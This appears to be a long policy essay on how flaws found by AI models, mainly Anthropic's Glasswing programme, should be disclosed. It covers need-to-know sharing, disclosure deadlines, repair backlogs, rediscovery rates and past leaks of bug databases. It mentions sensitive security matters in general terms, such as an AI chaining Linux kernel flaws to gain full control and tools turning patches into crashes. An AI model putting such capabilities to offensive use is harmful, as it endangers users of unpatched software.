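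On May 18, Anthropic confirmed that it was loosening the rules to let partners share findings, tools and code, at their own discretion, with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, subject to the usual norms of responsible disclosure. Anthropic said that the programme had matured and that wider sharing would do more for defence. Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter, but Babu reported that Anthropic had begun telling partners the week before. Quartz had also reported that banks with access were passing findings to smaller banks, so the old rules may have been applied less strictly than they were written.

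None of these accounts identifies an attack that the old rules prevented or made possible, so the episode can't show how much secrecy is best. But the two sides were closer than the dispute suggests. Gottheimer accepted the need for vetting and asked for sharing with "known, trusted organizations". Under the new rules, partners should still leave time for patches and limit detail that attackers could use. A small bank needs to know that it is affected and how to protect itself, but it doesn't need a working exploit. The first four fields and some advice would cover its needs. The original terms limited sharing to members of the programme, although who needed to know depended on who ran the affected software.

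The new terms have a weakness of their own. Each partner decides for itself whom to tell, which creates the conditions for the unilateralist's curse. If 50 partners held the same finding and each had a 1% chance of releasing it too soon, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 39%. With 200 partners, it would be about 87%. In June, Anthropic announced an expansion to roughly 200 partners (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Most partners probably know mainly about flaws in their own software, which makes the real risk smaller.

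Wider sharing also did not change who sees the findings first. The Next Web reported critics' complaint that the organisations inside Glasswing still get a head start. In June, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter described selective access as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the best tools. A developer that controls a restricted channel has similar power over who hears about a danger, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to review the list of readers.

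### When nobody can connect the facts

The main objection to compartments is that defenders may miss a problem because each of them holds only one piece of it. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA knew one future hijacker had a US visa and another had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI did not learn this in time to find them. In its 2004 report, the commission urged intelligence agencies to replace their need-to-know culture with a need to share.

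Software flaws can combine in the same way. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it reported that Mythos Preview had linked several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine. A reviewer who saw only one flaw in such a chain might reasonably call it minor. If an AI reports 100 flaws, there are 4,950 possible pairs. If the developer divides the flaws equally among ten compartments, the members of each see 45 pairs, or 450 in total, and no one sees both flaws in the other 91% of pairs.

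*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that if countries don't share their research with each other, they will duplicate successes and repeat expensive failures.

The best reply is that people can make most of these connections without seeing all the detail. A coordinator who can see the category and affected software for all 100 flaws will notice when two are in the same program, and can bring together the reviewers who hold them. This would have worked for the Linux chain, where every flaw was in the kernel. Workers at Oak Ridge needed to know how much uranium they could safely keep in one place, and in what form, but they didn't need the design of the bomb. On this view the Army applied need-to-know badly, because people who handle a dangerous material need to know how to avoid an accident.

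Overseers can usually spot links between discoveries without the full details, but some links are visible only in those details. For example, a flaw in one program may matter because of an obscure behaviour in another. Finding such links takes someone who can read everything, and that person would be an ideal target for spies. An AI could do the comparison and pass on only the links it found, but then one system would hold every secret, and overseers would again be relying on its judgement of what was worth mentioning.

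The other gap is that people can't ask about a danger they don't know exists. The workers at Oak Ridge didn't know to ask Los Alamos, and they learned of the danger only because Segrè happened to visit. Similarly, a hospital outside Glasswing can't request a warning about a software flaw it has never heard of. A restricted channel therefore needs someone inside it whose job is to look for people outside who are at risk. For a software flaw, that search usually starts with whoever maintains the code.

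## The case for telling those who can fix the flaw, with a deadline

Often only the people who maintain a piece of software can fix a flaw in it. Coordinated disclosure therefore gives them the details privately, with a deadline. If an AI system found the flaw, it would still report first to its overseers at the AI developer, who would then contact the maintainers and track the deadline.

### How the deadline came about

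In November 1988 a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which took private reports of flaws and passed them to the companies responsible. CERT/CC generally published nothing until a fix was ready, so companies faced few consequences for ignoring reports, and many ignored them.

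Frustrated researchers began to publish full details of flaws, often with working exploits, on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. Companies had to respond, but attackers could read the list too. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy". The security writer Bruce Schneier defended it in a 2007 essay, arguing that companies treated secret flaws as a public relations problem and that only publication made them fix the flaws.

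The compromise was a private report with a time limit. In October 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to hunt for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google soon added a 14-day grace period for companies whose fix was nearly ready.

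### What a deadline does to each side

A publication deadline makes delay more expensive for the company that can fix the flaw. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fix would cost the company $50,000 and that the flaw, while secret, has a 10% chance of leading to an attack that causes $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $200,000, so the flaw is worth fixing. But if customers bear 95% of the damage, the company's expected loss is only $10,000, and ignoring the report is cheaper. Now suppose that publication would raise the chance of an attack to 60%, and that the company would bear 20% of the damage because everyone would know it had ignored a warning. Its expected loss becomes $240,000, so it has good reason to fix the flaw before the deadline.

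If the finder carried out the threat in this example, total expected damage would rise from $200,000 to $1.2 million, and customers would bear most of it. So deadlines do the most good when companies believe finders will enforce them and finders rarely have to publish an unpatched flaw.

Companies do seem to respond to disclosure deadlines. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that publishing a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, and by early 2022 the companies had fixed 351 of them (93%). But nearly two-thirds of those flaws were in products from Microsoft, Apple and Google, which, unlike a volunteer with a day job, can move staff onto an urgent fix.

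The deadline restrains the finder as well. Companies are guaranteed time before the flaw becomes public, and finders know when they can publish and take credit. A public deadline also makes it harder for an AI developer to withhold a finding, because an official who wanted to keep an exploit for spying would have to explain why the developer had missed its own deadline.

### One flaw, from candidate to publication

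Anthropic publishes the dates for some of the flaws its Claude models find, including a critical one in wolfSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt connections.

The process begins with a *candidate*, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produces, before anyone has checked it. People then *triage* the candidate by reproducing the problem, deciding whether it is real and rating its severity. One of six outside security firms usually does this and writes the report for the maintainers, but Anthropic's own security team triaged the wolfSSL flaw. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the company logged and reported the flaw on March 26, 2026, and the maintainers replied the same day. They released a patch 13 days later, on April 8. Anthropic waited another 55 days to publish the details, on June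 2.

Triage also catches flaws that the model rates too low. Anthropic's May figures could not show this because they covered only high-rated flaws. The company's public dashboard for November 2 compares Claude's ratings with the outside firms' ratings for 1,868 flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Claude rated 438 of these medium or low, and the firms raised 38 of the 438 (about 9%) to high or critical.

Waiting to publish a flaw's details after a patch gives users time to install it, but may protect them less than it seems to. An open-source project publishes its fixes, so anyone who compares the old and new code may be able to work out what was wrong. *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026), from the security firm Calif, describes a flaw in nginx, a widely used web server, that the firm found with Claude and reported on March 10. The fix came out on March 24, and the same day an automated AI tool read the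 change and produced a way to crash the unpatched program, before any advisory had named the affected part. Calif published its own account on April 10. The delay between the fix and that account hid the flaw only from people without such a tool.

### From 90 days to 30

On November 16, 2026, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for flaws it reports on or after January 1, 2027. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that Anthropic set the old deadlines assuming that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. The company believes neither assumption still holds, because models can help with the fixes and different models increasingly find the same flaws.

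| Situation | Earlier limit | From January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Any other severity | 90 days | 45 days |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| The maintainer doesn't reply, so Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| A patch is out, and Anthropic waits before giving full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

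Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that maintainers lose two-thirds of the time they had to check a serious flaw, fix it and release the patch.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows exceptions to its deadlines. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, or 7 more if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic will also agree on longer schedules for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The new limits don't cover findings that no human has reviewed.

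In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, complained that clauses in the earlier policy contradicted each other. He noted that Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, but also to wait 45 days after a patch. The new policy keeps both clauses with smaller numbers. It probably means that Anthropic may announce a flaw as soon as a patch exists, but holds back the full technical details for another 30 days.

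On that reading, if maintainers patch a serious flaw on day 29, its full details normally stay private until day 59. If they miss the deadline, the details could come out on day 30. This gives maintainers a strong reason to release a patch in time, perhaps before testing it properly. They also have an incentive to understate a flaw's severity. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view when the two disagree about severity, so a maintainer who calls a high-severity flaw medium gains 15 days.

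OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025, version dated September 22), by contrast, commits to no strict timeline, and the company usually goes public only with the maintainer's explicit consent. It may publish without consent if it has credible evidence of attacks, if it can't get a response, if the maintainer seems unlikely to act, or if publication is essential to protect people or required by law. A security engineer reviews every report before it goes out. The correspondence runs through a mailing list with restricted access, so OpenAI combines coordinated disclosure outside the company with need-to-know access inside it.

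Both companies expected AI to find many more flaws. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* argued that more numerous and more complex bugs might take longer to fix sustainably, so it left the timelines open. Seventeen months later, Anthropic argued that defenders had less time than before. Under OpenAI's approach, conscientious maintainers don't have to rush out a bad patch to meet a deadline, but negligent ones face less pressure, because OpenAI has to decide in each case that a maintainer has failed to act. Outsiders also can't use a missed deadline to notice that OpenAI itself is holding on to a flaw.

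### The repair backlog

By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Maintainers of 680 open-source projects had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, without outside review. To Anthropic's knowledge, the maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12%.

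On May 22, the same dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, according to a message on Openwall's (2026) open-source security mailing list. In just over five months, the share with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers patched roughly three flaws a day, and at that pace they would need almost four years to clear the reports they already have. This is probably an overestimate, since patches lag behind reports and some reports will turn out to be wrong or not worth fixing.

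Many other findings have not reached a maintainer. About 28,000 candidates have been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported directly. Anthropic has also lacked the capacity to report some flaws that reviewers have confirmed. The firms confirmed 6,009 findings, and only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route, so there could be as many as 4,100 of these flaws, minus any duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) named human validation as the bottleneck.

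This makes the backlog itself dangerous. A thief who broke into one project's ticket system would get the flaws in one program, whereas Anthropic's records cover hundreds of programs. They include severity ratings, which the thief could use to decide where to start, and, for many flaws, steps for reproducing them. The outside firms hold parts of the same material.

A stolen flaw loses most of its value once users have installed the fix, so slow repairs make theft more worthwhile and give thieves longer to attempt it. If each stored flaw had a 1% chance of leaking every month (another invented figure), a flaw that took three months to fix would have a 3% chance of leaking before the fix, and one that took four years would have a 38% chance.

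The number of flaws in the store also depends on how long fixes take. By Little's law, from queueing theory, the average number of items in a steady queue equals their arrival rate times their average wait. Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day between May and November. At that rate, there would be about 1,900 reported but unfixed flaws at any time if every fix took 90 days, and about 640 if every fix took 30. A 30-day deadline doesn't guarantee 30-day fixes, though. Where maintainers can't keep up, the store shrinks only because Anthropic publishes flaws that attackers can still use.

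Anthropic has been reluctant to publish findings once the deadline passes. In June, Garrity used the dashboard's ledger, a dated public list of hash commitments to the findings, to count ten that had passed the 90-day limit without publication. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding some high- and critical-severity flaws past the limit, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. Waiting may well have protected users, but maintainers who have seen one deadline slip have less reason to take the next one seriously.

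### VulnCheck's lower count

Garrity's verdict in November was harsh. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 entries, about 0.5% of the year's total, in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. Garrity knew of only two that attackers had exploited. He also counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. He questioned the 94.2% rate because Anthropic had marked 1,654 ledger entries as duplicates and withdrawn another 419.

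The small number of attacks could mean either that the flaws were of little use to attackers, as Garrity suggests, or that maintainers heard about them in time.

The ledger's 217 fixed flaws are far fewer than the dashboard's 629 patched flaws, probably because the two figures measure different things. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, the ledger's groups include 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers and the 217 fixed ones. Together these make 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total of 5,087 reported flaws, so nearly all of the other 412 patched flaws must be listed in the ledger only as reported. Anthropic reveals the project and the kind of bug only when a flaw's disclosure window closes, and it presumably waits until then to mark the flaw as fixed. This explanation is inferred from the numbers and does not come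 from Anthropic.

In September, VulnCheck noted that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed 202. By November the dashboard's figure had risen by 208 and the ledger's by only 15, so maintainers had kept fixing flaws while Anthropic published few of the results. Anthropic can still fairly be criticized for the delay, because all 421 of the earlier patches were more than 45 days old by November 2, and the policy then in force meant that the details of most of them should have been public.

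KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German-language analysis, also concluded that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading. It added that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly. So neither 217 nor 629 covers everything Project Glasswing has fixed.

Garrity's doubts about the 94.2% rate are better founded. Anthropic includes duplicates in the rate, along with real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix because, for example, attackers can't normally reach the affected code. Anthropic also prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, so the rate may not hold for less severe ones.

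### Who will fix it, and how many reports they can take

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can fix the flaw. Some programs have no active maintainer, and an outside coordinator can pass on a report but can't make anyone write a patch. Publication at the deadline at least lets users switch to another program. In the pathogen case there may be no equivalent of a maintainer or a patch, and a developer that followed the same rule would then publish the hazard with no fix available.

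The fix also has to arrive in time. The PHP team took about two years to fix one of its critical bugs. With a strict deadline, the team might have decided sooner, but the finder might also have published the bug before it was patched. Offering help may work better than a threat when the maintainers are volunteers. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can, and agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many findings.

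Finally, maintainers need to be able to get through the reports, and the number keeps growing. Evans (2026) reports in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers are using GitHub's private reporting channel at record scale. One response is to let maintainers do the checking. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a free service that sends unreviewed findings straight to projects that ask for them. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, asked for the findings and received 45 reported vulnerabilities at once on November 5.

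In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the maintainers accepted 5 of the 45 reports (11%) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and 3 were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the weakness it described. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but were far too long and too often called bugs vulnerabilities. Almost two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. He wrote that it would be reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

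Neither curl's 11% nor the outside firms' 94.2% is a fair guide to how many of the 28,000 unreviewed candidates are real vulnerabilities. Even the lower rate would mean about 3,100, and the higher one would mean about 27,000.

Under a new policy, the curl team keeps fewer vulnerabilities secret by handling minor ones in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. That seems sensible for flaws that would be of little use to attackers, provided the team rates them correctly.

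The alternative is to check more before reporting. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked private reports for six projects. This spares the maintainers a great deal of work, but it delays telling them about any real flaws. Anthropic's 30 days begin only when it sends a report, so a flaw still waiting for review has no deadline, and someone else may find it in the meantime.

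## The case for early publication, and how soon others find the same thing

Advocates of early publication think a flaw found with AI seldom stays secret for long. An AI should still report to its overseers first, because an AI that published its own findings would bring back the unilateralist's curse. But the overseers should then tell the public within days, often before a fix exists.

### What secrecy costs defenders

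Users can often protect themselves from an unpatched flaw, for example by switching off the affected feature, but only if they know about it. Secrecy also limits who can work on the fix. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, a small closed group is less likely to find the best fix, because it may overlook legitimate ways people use the code and has less capacity for testing.

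Private lists also waste effort. According to Tom's Hardware, Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained that researchers were finding identical bugs with AI tools and filing them separately on a private list, where they couldn't see each other's reports. Maintainers spent their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier.

Secrecy also gives power to whoever holds the secret. The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether its agencies should disclose the flaws they find or keep them for spying. But Herr, Schneier and Morris pointed out in *Taking Stock* (2017) that outsiders know little about how many flaws the agencies keep or what kind they are. An AI developer with thousands of unreported findings is in a similar position, although Anthropic at least publishes its totals.

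Security researchers have long distrusted secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and the mathematician Claude Shannon later advised designers to assume that the enemy does know. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) accepts that hiding a system can make an attacker's job harder, but argues that relying on this gives people a false sense of security, because the flaw exists whether or not anyone has described an attack on it.

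This tradition supports early publication less than it seems to. Kerckhoffs was writing about designs, and a good design stays safe after everyone has read it, whereas an unpatched flaw becomes more dangerous with every attacker who learns of it. The paper doesn't recommend publishing every detail, and it reports that security researchers generally prefer disclosure in stages. So advocates of early publication must also assume that attackers will learn of the flaw anyway.

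### Are flaws found by AI secret at all?

Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects. On April 28, 2026, in the oss-security mailing list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley wrote of being tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw a researcher had found with a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots), and to stop using embargoes for such flaws.

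Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, reasoning that a model will give similar answers to anyone who asks similar questions, so flaws found this way "should be considered already publicly known". In May, Bachmeyer added that finders can't know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet about the results, and that one malicious user is enough. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, wrote that "embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. Tarreau now releases fixes without an embargo and removes unneeded detail from the accompanying notes.

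Stanley also had practical reasons. The projects had so many private reports to manage that people were accidentally breaking embargoes. Developers were using public AI services to help write fixes for flaws that were still secret. If the projects published reports as soon as they received them, more people could help. Bachmeyer thought that using a cloud AI service should count as breaking an embargo, because attackers would have so much to gain from breaking into such a service.

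Colleagues who preferred the existing system told Stanley that some business contracts bar the AI provider from learning from customers' prompts. They also said that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, by which time a 90-day embargo would be over. Both points address the worry that a model might repeat the secret to another user, but not the risk that someone steals the prompts from the provider.

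Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argued in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the old bargain between researchers and maintainers had broken down. Maintainers used to owe researchers a quick reply and public credit in return for insight and confidentiality. Valsorda thinks neither insight nor confidentiality is scarce now that maintainers and attackers can run the same models. The hard part is working out which findings are real, and attackers probably struggle with that too.

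The Linux kernel's security team has made this view a rule. Anyone who finds a bug with AI help must treat it as public, because in the team's experience such bugs surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". But reporters should not publicly share a *reproducer*, which is code that triggers the bug. They should only mention that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately.

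### How often people found the same flaw before AI

Governments cared about rediscovery long before AI could find software flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explained that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose a flaw their spies could use. Two research teams published estimates of the rediscovery rate in 2017.

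*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. It uses the group as a stand-in for a government with a secret stockpile. The researchers divided the 14 years into equal intervals and measured the share of the group's flaws that became public in each one, removing those flaws from the stockpile before the next interval. The median share was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the whole period, the share was 40%.

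Herr and colleagues used public and company records of more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two independent parties had reported it. The overall rate was 12.7%. It was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, but only 2 of the 57 OpenSSL flaws had a second finder on record. (The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. Two teams found the famous Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, and OpenSSL's records credit only one.)

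The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. RAND measured how often a flaw in one group's private collection became public, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker. The estimates also cover different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from specialists who wanted working exploits, whereas many people search popular browsers and phones for the rewards that companies pay. Easier flaws also seem to attract more duplicate reports. Bugcrowd, which runs such reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that its duplicate rate was 16.9% for the most serious flaws and above 25% for the next two grades.

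Neither team could measure how often an attacker finds a flaw that a defender is keeping secret, because attackers have no reason to announce it. Lillian Ablon, the RAND report's lead author, said the ideal would be to compare several private collections of flaws. The nearest thing to such a comparison covers only five serious flaws, from a leaked set of US National Security Agency tools. According to Herr and colleagues, one of the five had already turned up in someone else's attacks.

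### What AI tools now find twice

The best-documented case of two AI teams finding the same flaw is in OpenSSL. AISLE, a security company that uses AI to find and fix flaws, reported the flaw on January 6, 2026. Anthropic independently reported it on March 10, 63 days later, according to Fort in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*. OpenSSL released the fix on April 7, so the flaw was still secret when Anthropic reported it. If OpenSSL had released the fix within 30 days of AISLE's report, the flaw would have been public before Anthropic reported it.

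AISLE had found five of the seven flaws OpenSSL fixed that day, and outside teams had independently found three of those five. That is a much higher share than 2 in 57, but the sample is very small and OpenSSL rated all three as low severity. AISLE had found all twelve flaws OpenSSL fixed in January, and Fort describes April's release as the first with independent reports from several AI teams.

Other projects report similar overlaps. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in the oss-security thread that perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once. Clemens Lang of Red Hat had seen independent groups using LLMs report the same issue during an embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman said the Linux kernel receives duplicate reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Garrity noticed that several flaws in Anthropic's ledger seem to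 have been patched before Anthropic reported them, so someone else may have found them first.

Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's Project Zero changed its disclosure rules in November partly because several parties, including malicious ones, are now more likely to find the same bug. The team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year.

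Cheap models can repeat many of these discoveries. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten small or inexpensive models the files containing real flaws that AI had found before. No single run rediscovered most of the flaws, but repeated runs did. Spreading the runs over different models worked better still because they missed partly different flaws. However, an attacker who started with a whole program would first have to find the right files, unless a rumour indicated where to look. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of what it was about.

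Peter Gutmann replied to Bachmeyer that at least some of Claude's findings differ each time it runs the same query. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) measured this by running each test five times. Of 158 known flaws that the models found at least once, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Only 14% of the models' additional reports appeared in all five, and about half appeared in just one. The known flaws were ones that Snyk's own scanner reports, so they were probably easier to find than most. The additional reports would include any new discoveries, but presumably also many false alarms.

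So one person who repeats another's search may well miss an unusual flaw. But attackers can run a search many times, and many people are searching. Tarreau argues that a determined researcher with a small model can find what a bigger model finds, only more slowly. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's record in this field, reports signs that people with no track record can now find flaws. It also suggests that code owners have gained most so far, because their disclosures grew faster than outside researchers' did.

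### How much risk an embargo adds

The risk of rediscovery depends on how often attackers would find a flaw and how long the embargo lasts. Suppose that attackers find it at a steady average rate of *r* times a year, and that the embargo lasts *T* years. The chance that nobody finds it in that time is exp(−*rT*), so the chance that somebody does is

P = 1 − exp(−*rT*)

RAND's figure corresponds to a rate of about 0.06. The other two rates in the table are illustrative. At a rate of 2, attackers would take six months on average to find the flaw, and at a rate of 20, about 18 days. The last column, *T* − P/*r*, shows how long, on average, an attacker would know about the flaw before a 90-day embargo ended.

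| Yearly rate | Found within 30 days | Found within 90 days | Average time known to an attacker in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 16 hours |
| 2 | 15% | 39% | 19 days |
| 20 | 81% | 99% | 72 days |

A 39% risk does not by itself justify publishing at once, because publication tells attackers about the flaw with near certainty. It reduces their opportunity only if it gets users a fix or workaround sooner. If a private fix would take 90 days and the rate is 2, publication has to get them one in less than 19 days. At RAND's rate it would have to do so in less than 16 hours, which is hardly ever realistic. At a rate of 20, anything under 72 days is an improvement. These limits still favor publication too much, because it informs every attacker at once, while rediscovery may inform only one.

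The kernel's rule makes sense given these numbers, because duplicate reports arrive within days and a large community of developers can help with a public bug. Publishing a bug in a program with one volunteer maintainer might attract many attackers and no extra help.

Nobody has measured the rate at which attackers find the same flaws. If Samba's embargoes lasted 90 days (an assumption), duplicates for a third of its bugs would imply a rate of about 1.6 a year, but that counts only people who report what they find. Attackers may be fewer, and they don't use every flaw they could. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws it identified in the first half of 2026 (CyberScoop, 2026). That is 1.3%, about the same as for all flaws disclosed in that period.

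A steady rate also describes a mixture of easy and hard flaws poorly. Second finders reported 21.9% of Android flaws within a year, which implies a rate of about 0.25 per year. At that rate, they would have reported 6% within 90 days, but they actually reported 20%. Most of the duplicates came early, probably because some flaws were easy enough for several people to find at about the same time. Duplicates also become rarer once a patch is out, because people have little reason to report a flaw that the maker has already fixed. A developer that used the average rate would make the embargo too long for the easy flaws and perhaps too short for the hard ones.

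### Discoveries that others can't easily repeat

The main weakness in treating every AI-found flaw as public is that some flaws are far more expensive to find than others. In the oss-security thread, Greg Dahlman contrasted a flaw that someone finds with a small free model on a Mac Mini with one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. Some of Stanley's colleagues similarly argued that public AI services are slow and expensive, so calling such flaws trivial to find is like saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw.

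In *Documentation* (2026), a May exchange with Tarreau about the kernel's rules, even Torvalds proposed making AI-found bugs public only if they were found with more or less standard tools, not "nation-state level efforts". Tarreau thought the claim that such bugs aren't secret was "only 99.9% true", since a skilled or lucky user can get a result that others won't. Tarreau wanted an exception for those cases but didn't know how to word it. Most reporters believed they had done something exceptional, yet the team had received up to three reports of the same issue within two days.

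Duplicates can also mislead maintainers about how easy flaws are to find, because only the easier flaws tend to produce them. If Samba receives a third of its valid bugs more than once, some of the other two-thirds may be flaws that nobody else would find for years.

A developer with an unreleased model can't assume that its findings belong in that group. Fort thinks Anthropic probably used Mythos to find the shared OpenSSL flaw, and AISLE had found it two months earlier with a system that combines several models. If a finding does depend on the stronger model, it will probably stay secret only until attackers get a comparable one. The rate of rediscovery could then jump from almost zero to several times a year, so a developer holding old findings should review them whenever a rival releases a better model.

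Publication also does little to speed up a fix when the maintainers are already overloaded. Dahlman expects it to slow them down by forcing them to drop other work. Bagnall thinks the case for releasing fixes to everyone at the same time is now stronger, because attackers can use an LLM to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit. Writing for Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that a process based on people and trust is still needed despite AI's speed.

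A developer could estimate how easily others would find a particular flaw by giving the same program to several cheap public models, without saying where the flaw is, and running each many times. If the models find it quickly, the developer should assume that attackers can too. If they never find it, a longer embargo is easier to defend, though a skilled attacker may do better than the models. The developer should run the models on its own machines, or the test will leave copies of the flaw with another company. For a hazard that defenders can't fix, such as a more dangerous pathogen, quick rediscovery would be alarming but would not by itself justify publication.

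Attackers can also steal the secret. If leaks happen at a steady rate of *l* a year, the chance that an attacker learns the secret during the embargo becomes 1 − exp(−(*r* + *l*)*T*). For a discovery that only an unreleased model can make, *r* may be close to zero, in which case almost all of the risk would come from leaks.

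## Do restricted channels keep their secrets?

Several organisations have lost control of information about unpatched flaws that only a limited group was supposed to see. Some thieves stole a password, and others already had legitimate access. The harm ranged from a few wrongly paid rewards to a worldwide outbreak of malicious software. The known cases are too few to show how often such channels leak, but they show how secrets get out and when the loss is serious.

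### Five known or suspected leaks

In early 2013 a hacking group broke into the database where Microsoft tracked flaws in its own software. Microsoft didn't mention the database in its public statement about the intrusion, and that part of the breach became public only in 2017, when five former employees described it to Reuters. According to Interaksyon's *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack* (2017), which carries the Reuters report, the database contained critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other widely used programs and was protected by little more than a password.

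Microsoft later compared the dates of other break-ins with the dates when flaws entered the database. Attackers had used some of the same flaws, but the company concluded that the attackers could have learned about them elsewhere. Three of the five former employees thought the study had too little data to settle the question. The study relied on automatic crash reports to detect attacks, and sophisticated attacks seldom cause crashes. Microsoft afterwards cut the database off from its corporate network and required a second login check.

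Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, published much more about a similar theft. According to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), an attacker got into its bug database, Bugzilla, with a privileged user's password. The user had apparently used the same password on another website that was breached. The attacker had access by September 2014, and perhaps a year earlier. Holley adds in *The Right Fix* that the intruder searched for one particular kind of bug.

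The attacker read 185 private entries, 53 of them about severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those 53 in the released version of Firefox when the attacker saw them. The attacker had from less than a week to 335 days to use the other ten before Mozilla fixed them. Mozilla knows of one that the attacker used, to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site.

Fast repairs limited the damage in this case, since about four-fifths of the severe flaws were useless against an up-to-date browser. A thief who copied Anthropic's list of reported flaws in November 2026 would have found a much larger share still usable, because maintainers had patched only about 12%.

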